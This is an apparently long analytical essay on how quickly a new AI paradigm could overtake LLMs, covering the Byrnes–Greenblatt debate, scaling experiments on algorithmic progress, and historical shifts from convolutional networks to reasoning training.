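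The two forecasts are closer on timing than their tone suggests. Greenblatt expects the transition to take between six months and a few years, with some chance of a decade, which overlaps with Byrnes's range. He is much more sceptical that a small team would do it. He gives about a 3% chance that a team with fewer than 32 H100s, or the equivalent, goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks while better-funded groups are still behind. He also gives about a 10% chance that AI makes a sudden jump equal to at least two years of ordinary progress before it can fully automate its own research.

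Another commenter argued that evolution proceeds by small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm might consist of, say, twenty separate innovations. Researchers who had found a few of them would have a weak or very expensive AGI and a lot of work left to do. A third person replied that you can develop a steam engine from cruder machines, but if you copy a finished one piece by piece, it may not run until you add the last piece.

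Byrnes accepts that a brain-like system will work badly before it works well, but says it will have to be nearly finished before it can do things LLMs can't. In an interview in February 2026, he compared LLMs to aeroplanes and the next paradigm to a rocket. A better heat shield is progress towards a rocket but doesn't improve an aeroplane, so people who care about aeroplanes will ignore it.

This reply protects the two-year figure, but it makes the figure depend partly on when the clock starts. The clock starts when a new method becomes impressive by the standard LLMs set, and LLMs have improved enormously since June 2025. As that standard rises, a rival must be closer to superintelligence to meet it, so less time remains afterward, but the new method doesn't arrive any sooner.

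The reply also fails if parts of the new method can improve LLMs while it is still being developed. Greenblatt expects this because nearly every approach can be combined with imitation to some extent. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way. For example, when Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks what he means, and a reflex to repeat his words would hinder her learning. He also thinks LLM developers already know about the brain's other useful tricks.

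### What Byrnes has added since

Greenblatt's objection assumes that algorithms improve slowly over a long period, so Byrnes looked into what had improved in LLMs. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer itself, have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, far below the usual claims. He attributes much of the rest of the improvement to better data and to engineering that fits the software to particular chips.

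He concludes that researchers quickly bring a machine-learning method close to the best it can do with the data and hardware they have. If the same is true of a brain-like method, it won't need a long series of improvements before it matures. He thinks two differences from LLMs strengthen the case: the new method wouldn't depend on a collection of training data, and its experiments would need so few resources that they could be repeated very quickly. In July 2026 he added a note to the original post saying that any long tail of improvements in LLMs comes from their reliance on data and compute.

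Byrnes doesn't consider the LLM record strong evidence either way, and he points out that he has never trained an LLM. One critic listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that the main study behind Byrnes's estimate hadn't tested. A co-author of the study replied that they had only set out to explain progress up to 2023. Other critics objected that the study's experiments were too small to show gains that appear at scale.

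Better measurements also wouldn't fix an omission in Byrnes's efficiency figure. He leaves out human feedback, reinforcement learning for reasoning and the use of tools because they are hard to express as savings in compute. These techniques turned text predictors into products, and developers took years to work them out. A brain-like method might not need any of them, but if it needed equivalents, developing those could be the bottleneck he has been asking for.

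In the February interview he still expected, despite this, the next paradigm to go from "almost nobody's heard of it" to radical superintelligence in a year or two, or less. He added that this doesn't require AI to improve itself, because anyone who can build one system with human-level ability can speed it up and run a million copies.

### Whether the rivals to the transformer share a limit

Another objection is that something much better may not exist. One commenter pointed out that several designs, including Mamba and two modern recurrent networks called RWKV and xLSTM, have roughly matched the transformer without clearly beating it. If very different designs perform about equally well, they may all be close to a common limit, and most of the remaining gains may come from scale. The commenter also cited Beren Millidge, an AI researcher with a background in neuroscience, who thinks machine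 learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex".

Another reader answered that the limit could come from the whole approach. This seems right, because developers train all of these designs to predict text and adjust them by backpropagation. Their similar results are therefore evidence about network designs, but much weaker evidence about a new learning algorithm, which is what Byrnes expects. However, his only positive evidence that a new algorithm would do better is the brain, and the brain's advantage may come from something else. A commenter who had built models of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions, thought that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does. On that view, LLMs lack the parts that surround the cortex, and AGI would be an LLM with additions.

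### LLMs as searchers, and the Riemann hypothesis

The last objection is that LLM agents will discover the new paradigm before people do. In 2025, Byrnes replied that he expected LLMs to help only as tools, as PyTorch (a standard programming library for AI) and Google do, and not to become researchers themselves. He didn't much mind if he was wrong about that, because his subject was what happens after the discovery, but it matters a great deal for estimating how soon the discovery will come.

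Seventeen months later, an LLM solved his example of a stubborn problem, the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran four sets of checks, which all finished without errors the next day (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein 2026).

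The proof came soon after a failed attempt. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member asked an unreleased Claude to try to prove the hypothesis that summer. The model failed, but it improved a bound on a related problem. In August, about three months before the proof, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

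Byrnes's reply to Christiano still holds. Generations of mathematicians had every incentive to find a proof and didn't, even though one existed all along, so the failure to find a better learning algorithm is still poor evidence that there isn't one. Byrnes's guess that hard problems may have tidy solutions is harder to judge. The first proof was enormous, but a shorter version of 76,000 lines followed within five days, and Rubinstein has confirmed both.

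His doubt about money looks weaker. Companies spent billions of dollars on general-purpose AI, not on the Riemann hypothesis, and that AI then helped to solve the hypothesis. A tool that people built for other reasons can help solve a problem that direct funding has long failed to solve, and people could find a new paradigm the same way.

The proof most weakens the comparison with PyTorch and Google. Alpöge chose the general approach, so Claude did not work alone, but by Alpöge's account it was well ahead of its human partner by the end, which no programming library has ever been. The proof is also hard to reconcile with the idea that imitation can't go beyond existing human knowledge. In the summer of 2026 Byrnes was still arguing that mathematicians could quickly absorb the latest AI results because these fitted into concepts they already had. The Riemann proof has been harder to absorb.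 Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide for human readers still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

Byrnes could reasonably answer that proving a conjecture isn't the same as inventing a field. He thinks LLMs fall short when they have to build new concepts on top of other new concepts for years. Noam Brown of OpenAI made a similar distinction in August 2026, when he said the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics" (quoted in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge). The Riemann hypothesis also came with an exact statement and a program that could check any proposed proof, whereas nobody can say exactly what the next paradigm should be, and a promising result in a toy model may mean nothing.

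But the second of these defences is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If a brain-like method needs as little compute as Byrnes believes, testing a candidate also takes little compute, and LLM agents could try thousands of them at full size instead of relying on small-scale tests. The less compute the method needs, the better the agents' chances of finding it, and his estimate of 5 to 25 years assumed that people would do the searching.

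## Training experiments on how a method's advantage changes with scale

A good result in a toy model can mislead because one method's advantage over another may grow or shrink as compute increases. Researchers can study this in the last change of paradigm by training small transformers and small LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, and measuring how the gap between them changes as both get bigger. The results matter most for demonstrating that a new method works, because they suggest how large and expensive a test has to be before a better method looks better.

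### How the gain depends on compute

If the old method reaches a given error with C FLOP of training compute and the new method reaches it with C/f, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is f.

Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can get rid of all its error. The part that training can remove, the reducible error, usually follows a power law. Write it as a·C^(−α) for the old method and b·C^(−β) for the new one. The two methods do equally well when

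a·C^(−α) = b·(C/f)^(−β)

and solving for f gives

f = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents α and β are equal, the gain doesn't depend on compute C, so one small experiment is enough to measure it. If β is larger than α, the gain keeps growing with compute. The constants a and b determine the scale at which the new method overtakes the old one.

As an example, we can use the curves that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) fitted to its own training runs. For LSTMs, a is 39.7 and α is 0.067. For modern transformers, b is 86.2 and β is 0.093. The ratio α/β is 0.72, so the formula becomes roughly f = 0.00024 × C^0.28. At 10^16 FLOP, C^0.28 is about 30,000 and the gain is about 7. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.28, or 1.9, so even a small difference between the exponents makes the gain grow a lot over many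 orders of magnitude.

| Compute used by the LSTM (FLOP) | Transformer's gain | Gain if a bad implementation wastes 90% of the transformer's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 10^18 | 26 | 2.6 |
| 10^20 | 94 | 9 |
| 10^22 | 340 | 34 |

The last column describes a hypothetical method with the same slope as the transformer and a tenfold handicap. It would lose to the LSTM in the smallest test and beat it easily in the largest.

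### Where a 22,000-fold improvement came from

The experiments were a response to an earlier estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token of data becomes more effective every year. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. Over nine years, that compounds to a reduction by a factor of about 22,000.

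Ho and colleagues warned that they hadn't seen a gain that large in their data, and that recent inventions might do little for small models. They also tried versions of their model in which the exponents change. These fitted almost as well, so published results couldn't show whether progress came from a steady stream of inventions or from a few whose benefits grow with compute. Their preferred version assumes that a transformer cuts reducible error by the same percentage at every scale, and estimates the transformer's gain at only 7.2 times.

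Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to try to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain. They started with ablations, which replace one component of a model and measure how much worse it gets. Using a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they compared how much compute each variant needed to reach the same loss. The largest gain, 1.87 times, came from moving the normalisation steps, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. A better algorithm for adjusting the weights gave a gain of 1.67 times, a newer way of encoding word order 1.44, and a newer activation function 1.17. The choice of learning rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

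These gains also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer by reverting four components to older versions. Based on the separate ablations, the modern transformer should have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform even worse than it did in a Model T. The swap would then exaggerate how much better the new engine is.

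Next they trained families of models on web text, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters for transformers and 1.6 to 20.5 million for LSTMs. The modern transformer's scaling exponent was 0.093 and the retro version's was 0.089, so the later refinements hardly changed the slope. The LSTM's was much lower, at 0.067. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a reducible error of 3.4, and 29 times as efficient at 2.5. (The rounded coefficients in the worked example give about 7 and 25.) Extending the lines to 2017 compute levels gives an advantage of about 77 times.

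Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefit of changing how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data also depends on scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that put too much compute into the larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022 with Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this correction from the published scaling laws, without training new models. The two rules give similar results at moderate scales but diverge at larger ones, and by 2023 the benefit had increased to a factor of 3.7.

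At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the paper's figure for 2023, the switch to transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the correction 3.7-fold and everything else about 2.6-fold, for a total of 3,360-fold. Because these gains multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which gives transformers and the correction 88% between them. At 10^16 FLOP, all the progress together might give only a 20-fold gain. The 3,360-fold total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and better data or many small inventions could explain the difference.

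### How far to trust the extrapolation

The experiments were small. The final runs took three days on eight V100s, an older NVIDIA chip, and the largest transformer had about one 55,000th as many parameters as DeepSeek-V4. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP. The figure of 352 therefore comes from extending a fitted line about 100,000 times beyond the data. The figure of 29 probably relies on that line too, because an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach that level of error.

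Small errors in the slope change the total greatly when the curves are extrapolated this far. If the curves still matched the measurements at 10^16 FLOP, a 25% smaller gap between the exponents would reduce the total from 3,360 to 485, and a 25% larger gap would raise it to 35,860. The LSTM's slope could also be wrong, because hardly anyone has tried to scale LSTMs and better settings might make them improve faster. An earlier version of the study gave 91 times for 2017, while the current one gives 77.

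In every variation Gundlach and colleagues tried, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress, though the size of their contribution is much less certain.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for the transformer, based on published figures. In the original translation experiments, the best earlier model took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and a transformer matched it with 3.3 × 10^18. From this and a second comparison, the researchers estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain in compute efficiency. They also trained small language models of two sizes to test individual components.

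| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (parts of the attention layer share their records of earlier text) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and a faster attention program together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

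A researcher who tested only the smaller model would have rejected both attention changes, which many large models now use in some form. But the experiment shows only that the changes do less harm at the larger size, since neither has a gain above 1 there. Even that is uncertain, because both changes reach a lower best loss than the baseline on the larger model, which is inconsistent with gains below 1. Sanderson and colleagues class the other three changes as independent of compute, yet their combined gain fell by almost half when the model doubled in size.

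### The dispute over how fast efficiency improves

A successor has to beat LLMs that are themselves becoming more efficient, and estimates of how quickly their efficiency is improving differ enormously. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that labs choose how much data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If labs with better algorithms need less data to compete, a statistical model will underestimate the effect of data and overestimate the improvement that comes with time. Whitfill roughly calculates that Ho and colleagues may have overstated the rate of progress ninefold, which would reduce a threefold improvement each year to about 13%, although the bias could also lead to underestimates.

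Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models on combinations of model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data improved results on a set of fairly easy tests as much as using 12 times the compute would, while the newest recipe improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. They think their models were too small to show some of the gains from recipes, since many recipes are designed to keep very large runs from failing.

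The highest estimates measure how little compute later developers need to match performance that someone else has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from December 2025, finds the least compute used to reach each score on a group of benchmarks and tracks how fast that amount fell. The results for individual scores range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which critics took as a sign that the method is unreliable. Later developers can also train their models on the output of larger ones, which the first developer to reach a new level can't do.

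| Source | What the estimate covers | Fall in compute needed, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small training experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extended to the compute of 2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues | Published models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Matching earlier models' benchmark scores, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

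Ho reviewed the dispute in an essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and guessed that progress, including post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Ho accepts that both better data and scale-dependent changes explain much of the progress, but thinks neither is clearly enough to explain all of it. The essay also describes the extrapolation across the five orders of magnitude between the experiments and the conclusion as heroic.

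In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an early LLM. This is a fall of about 2.5 times a year, close to the estimates in the middle of the table.

The choice of baseline can also create an illusion of progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of transformer every year with more compute and changes nothing else. The developer's measured efficiency rises by 63% a year if the baseline is an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all if the baseline is a simpler transformer. A long, smooth curve of efficiency gains is therefore poor evidence that researchers keep finding big ideas. In this account, the period produced one very big idea, and the rest of the curve came mostly from more compute.

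The importance of data also puts some candidates to replace the LLM at a disadvantage. A text diffusion model can train on the same improved text as an ordinary LLM, but a world model that learns from video and actions can't use most of it.

### Why small tests can hide a better method

Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could prevent people from discovering better methods as well as from using them. Some methods might make small models worse and large ones better, and only a group with a lot of compute would find out. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, draws a similar lesson from joint work with Sanderson. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative efficiency gain to changes that help mainly at large scale, and concludes that labs with big computers have a strong advantage in research.

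Tom Davidson, whose forecasting model appeared earlier, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also notes that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer groups can afford runs at the largest scale. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, more than most independent researchers can get.

For a change as large as the transformer, Davidson's position looks stronger. Gundlach and colleagues saw both the transformer's advantage and its steeper slope at small scale, using eight old chips, though they knew what to look for and had a well-tuned design to test.

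A new method is more likely to start with a handicap, such as clumsy code or badly chosen settings. With the exponents in the worked example, making up for a tenfold handicap takes about 3,800 times as much compute. A group whose compute budget grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical trend for notable models, would need almost six years to reach that scale. A group that already has that much compute could get the same result from its next run.

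But large experiments have become cheap in absolute terms. The AI company Magic reported in September 2026 that it spent about $4 million on a run of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. At that price, 10^22 FLOP costs about $25,000, and in the table above even the badly built method has a 34-fold advantage at that scale. Many university groups could afford one such run but would struggle to afford the hundreds that a new method may need before anyone finds settings that work.

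The correction to Kaplan's rule is the best example of an error that small tests failed to reveal. Later work traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in the experiments. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the correction took until 2022 because finding the error required many huge training runs and because the error made little difference until models were very large. Once it did make a difference, researchers found it fairly quickly.

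### Why more compute makes a better method easier to notice

Scale dependence can also help a new paradigm emerge faster, because as compute increases, researchers need less skill and luck to recognise a method whose advantage grows with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, gives the example of a world where nobody had invented the transformer and somebody tried a terrible version of it today. That version might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, where a good version would be 1,000 times as efficient, but nobody could miss a hundredfold improvement.

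Forethought describes this as pools of possible improvements, with a new pool opening each time compute passes a threshold. If this is right, past rates of discovery may be a poor guide to future ones, since the next pool could contain much more or much less than the last. The note's figures come from the earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues. On those figures, efficiency rose 21,400-fold by 2025 along the actual path of compute, but would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

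Forethought also argues that Gundlach and colleagues underestimate the effect of scale. They assume that mixture-of-experts models give a constant gain of about two times, but Forethought cites two other papers that found gains of seven and 20 times, growing with compute.

The argument works only if somebody runs the new method at large scale. A lab that uses 10^26 FLOP to train an LLM learns nothing about world models from it, so only the compute that goes to alternatives matters. Forethought's example also uses an unusually weak baseline. A crude transformer would beat an LSTM today because nobody has spent billions of dollars improving LSTMs, whereas a real successor has to beat LLMs that thousands of people have been tuning for years.

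Greater scale can also remove an advantage. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped at low compute but hurt at high compute. A new method that looks excellent in a small test may likewise lose its advantage at larger scale, so labs have good reason to be sceptical until they see results at several sizes.

Where the argument applies, a bigger computer shortens the demonstration stage. It helps much less with discovery, because it can make a good idea obvious only after somebody has had it. If Llion Jones is right that the field has narrowed to one design, the benefit could go mostly to improvements within that design.

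### A smaller lab's fiftyfold gain

Magic, which is developing AI for coding and AI research, says it is probably the smallest team in the world training models with a trillion parameters. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), it reports matching the base version of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model with about 50 times less compute, at a cost of about $500,000.

Magic measured how well each model predicted text that Magic's own model hadn't seen in training. Its scaling curve implied gains over DeepSeek-V4 of 48 times on private code, 45 times on recent research papers and 127 times on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The implied gains over NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra were 47, 35 and 15 times, respectively. Magic then trained a model with ten times as much compute. After a short round of reinforcement learning, that model solved 72% of a private set of competition problems, compared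 with 65% for DeepSeek-V4.

Magic made these measurements itself and hasn't released the model or described the recipe in detail. It also chose its training data to favour programming and AI research over subjects such as local news and sport, so the saving would be different for a general-purpose model. Outsiders can't tell how much of the saving came from the data and how much from changes to the model.

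To test each proposed change, Magic trains three models that span a hundredfold range of compute and fits a curve to the results. It keeps the change if the curve suggests that it will help at large scale. Magic found that many tricks that improve tiny models do nothing for big ones, and that it could delete some standard features of LLMs without harm. Measuring how a change's benefit varies with scale is a practical way to avoid being misled by small tests, and it doesn't require the largest computers. Magic still needed multimillion-dollar runs to confirm that the whole recipe worked.

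The gain came from tens of changes to the design, the training objective, the data and the algorithm that adjusts the weights. This counts against Byrnes's view that developers soon get close to the best a method can do, unless most of the gain came from data. Even a new paradigm ten times as efficient as DeepSeek's recipe would need about five times as much compute as Magic's version of the old one. If LLMs keep improving like this, a rival whose advantage is efficiency could take longer to demonstrate, even if it improves faster with scale.

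### Methods that do something different

All of these studies compare neural networks that predict text. The formula needs a common measure of error, and the more a new paradigm differs from an LLM, the harder it is to find one. For example, researchers can't directly compare the prediction error of a JEPA world model with an LLM's, so they would have to compare the two on tasks, where the results are noisier and depend heavily on which tasks they choose.

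Even among text predictors, the evidence for a large change in slope comes mainly from one pair of designs. Today's candidates may not have a better slope. For example, if text diffusion had the same slope as ordinary LLMs, its 12.8-fold training disadvantage would not shrink with scale, and only its speed in use could make it worth training.

The formula also fails if the old method stops improving before it reaches the new one's performance, because no amount of compute would then let it catch up. Byrnes expects a brain-like algorithm to have this kind of advantage, which wouldn't have to show up as a slightly steeper line on a graph. If the algorithm also needs as little compute as he thinks, owning a large computer would help only a little.

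## How long earlier method changes in deep learning took

Scaling experiments compare methods that researchers already know how to use well. The history of deep learning shows how long researchers took to learn to use new methods well, and how long everyone else then took to switch to them. In the table, the figures in brackets show the time since the previous stage. The last three methods have not replaced anything so far.

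| Method | Discovery | Demonstration | Maturity | Who demonstrated it, and with what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep convolutional networks | 1989 | 2012 (23 years) | About 2014 (2 years) | Three people at the University of Toronto, with two gaming graphics cards |
| Image diffusion | 2015 | 2020–21 (5–6 years) | 2022 (1–2 years) | Three people at Berkeley, with US government grants and free use of Google's chips; then OpenAI |
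| Transformer | 2017 | 2017 (same paper) | 2020–22 (3–5 years) | Eight people, nearly all at Google, with eight chips |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | About 2022 | 2024 (2 years) | 2025 (under a year) | OpenAI, with undisclosed hardware; DeepSeek's version used 512 chips |
| Capsule networks | 2011 | None | None | Three people at Google published the main attempt in 2017 |
| State-space models | 2021 | 2021–23, for some tasks | Only inside hybrids | Small university teams |
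| Text diffusion | 2021 | By 2026, for speed only | Not yet | Several labs and startups |

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides the same small filters over every part of an image, so it can recognise an edge or a curve wherever it appears. In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories used backpropagation to train one to read handwritten digits, and in the 1990s its successors read cheques in cash machines. If cheque reading counts as the demonstration, it came soon after the method, but wide adoption took very long, because most computer vision researchers kept using other methods until 2012.

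In autumn 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep convolutional network called AlexNet in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. With five guesses per photograph, AlexNet missed the right answer 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the best rival. Krizhevsky had trained its 60 million parameters on two gaming graphics cards. By 2014 nearly all the leading entries were deep convolutional networks.

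The wait was long because researchers lacked know-how as well as fast chips and labelled images, the two shortages usually blamed. Fei-Fei Li only began working on the idea for ImageNet, which has more than 14 million hand-labelled images, in 2006. Two later experiments described by Ho and colleagues show how much the missing know-how mattered. In 2022, Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network at its original size with modern training techniques, and it made 60% fewer errors. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that later models could match AlexNet with 44 times less training compute.

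If the cost of computing halves every two years, a 44-fold saving equals about eleven years of falling prices. Someone with perfect hindsight could have afforded to train a network as good as AlexNet around 2001, although ImageNet, the dataset used to train AlexNet, did not exist yet.

### Image diffusion

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into pictures. During training, a program adds random noise to an image in many small steps until nothing of the image is left, and a network learns to reverse the steps. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method. The four researchers worked at Stanford and Berkeley, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research, Khan Academy and several foundations.

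"Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics" introduced diffusion models in 2015 and tested them on simple synthetic data, handwritten digits and small photographs. On the digits, its model scored 317 bits on a measure of how well a model fits the data, close to the 325 bits of a generative adversarial network (GAN). GANs, introduced a year earlier, train one network to make images and another to spot the fakes. They came to dominate image generation, and diffusion got little attention for five years.

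In June 2020 Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet shown that diffusion models could make high-quality images. Their own method takes a clean image x₀, picks one of 1,000 noise levels t at random, and mixes in random noise ε:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. The network sees the noisy image x_t and guesses the noise, and training reduces the squared error of the guess:

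loss = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

The original theory gives some noise levels more weight than others. Dropping those weights improved the quality score on small photographs from 13.5 to 3.2 (lower is better). Most published models did worse, including all but one of the leading GANs.

Ho, Jain and Abbeel had a naval research award, a government graduate fellowship and chips from Google's free programme for researchers. Their network also used parts that others had developed since 2015, such as the transformer's way of encoding position, so part of the five-year delay was spent waiting for those parts. The rest seems to have been because few people were working on diffusion, and a bigger computer would hardly have shortened it.

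GANs stayed ahead on larger images for another year. In May 2021, *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* reported the first clear win for diffusion. On pictures of horses, OpenAI's diffusion model scored 2.6 and StyleGAN2, a leading GAN, scored 3.8, where lower is better. The diffusion model also used slightly less compute. That December, the models in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* came close to the best results after training on a single A100 chip. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 brought the method to the public in April 2022, and the open model Stable Diffusion followed in August. This last stage was quick because good results didn't require a huge computer.

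### The transformer's cheap start and expensive sequel

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) both described the transformer and showed that it beat the best translation systems. The larger version trained for three and a half days on one machine with eight P100 chips, using about 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. That version scored 28.4 on a standard English–German test, two points above the best earlier system, which combined several models.

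The wait between the transformer's discovery and its demonstration is zero years partly because of the starting point chosen. Researchers had been adding attention to recurrent networks since 2014, and several groups had used attention within a single passage for tasks such as reading comprehension. The transformer kept attention and removed everything else that carried information between words. Removing the recurrent part also let a chip process all the words of a training example at once, which saved a lot of time.

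The first transformer experiments took little compute, even counting the supporting tests. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the models in the transformer paper took a total of 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than twice what the best one took. This excludes the team's unpublished experiments, and the transformer paper credits one author with testing "countless model variants".

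Over the following years, researchers scaled the transformer up. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), the success of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, started a "gold rush" for ever larger language models. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, while GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes. Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it. That is nearly 14,000 times the compute used to train the original transformer less than three years earlier.

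A shortage of chips doesn't fully explain the three years between the transformer and GPT-3. Google DeepMind used roughly 10^23 FLOP to train its Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017, the year the transformer came out, so at least one company could have paid for a training run not far below GPT-3's size. But nobody yet had good evidence that such a large language model would be worth the money, and the software wasn't ready. Barnett dates three of the main techniques for splitting training across many chips to between November 2018 and October 2019.

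It took another two and a half years to get from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Compute grew much less in this period. PaLM, the largest model listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, only eight times as much as GPT-3. Much of the important work was teaching models to follow instructions with human feedback.

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that a successor to the transformer wouldn't have to repeat the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT. He is right about the first three years, which led up to GPT-3, because GPT-3's compute would now cost about $800,000 at the price Magic reported for its 2026 training run. But nearly half of the delay came after GPT-3, and a successor could skip that part only if today's post-training methods worked on it. A new kind of text model could probably use them with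 few changes, while a world model that plans in video might need new ones.

A successor would also have to perform much better than GPT-3 did, because it would be competing with models trained on 10^26 FLOP or more. A run of that size would cost about $250 million at Magic's price. A frontier lab could pay for that quickly but would want strong evidence first, as labs did between 2017 and 2020.

### How fast reasoning training spread

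OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024, without explaining in detail how it worked. Just over four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released an open model with similar scores and described its method.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives the recipe. DeepSeek gave its pretrained V3 model questions in mathematics, programming and logic and had it write 16 solutions to each. Each solution i got a reward r_i, mostly for being correct, and the training algorithm calculated its advantage:

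A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

It then made solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. For example, if 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, and a correct solution scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution then has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6.

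After 10,400 rounds of training, DeepSeek's model had raised its score on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. It had learned to write much longer solutions and to go back and check its steps. Its solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training to produce the finished R1. R1 scored 79.8% on the competition and o1 scored 79.2%, but o1 was still ahead on graduate-level science questions.

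The method depends on having a good model to begin with. If all 16 solutions are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the algorithm has no basis for favoring any of them. A model that solves each question 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of getting at least one of 16 attempts right. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has a 1.6% chance, so almost all of its training would be wasted. Someone who had thought of this method in 2018 would have had no model it could work on.

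Once such models existed, the extra cost was small. DeepSeek first tried the method on a model with 30 billion parameters. The full-scale training then took 512 H800 chips about twelve days, and the whole process used 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That excludes the earlier trials, staff and the base model, V3. Training V3 had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours, 19 times as much.

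Within six months of o1's release, most of the leading labs had a reasoning model. Google released an experimental one in December 2024, and Anthropic released one in February 2025. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 in January 2025 and Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B in March, according to the references in *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026).

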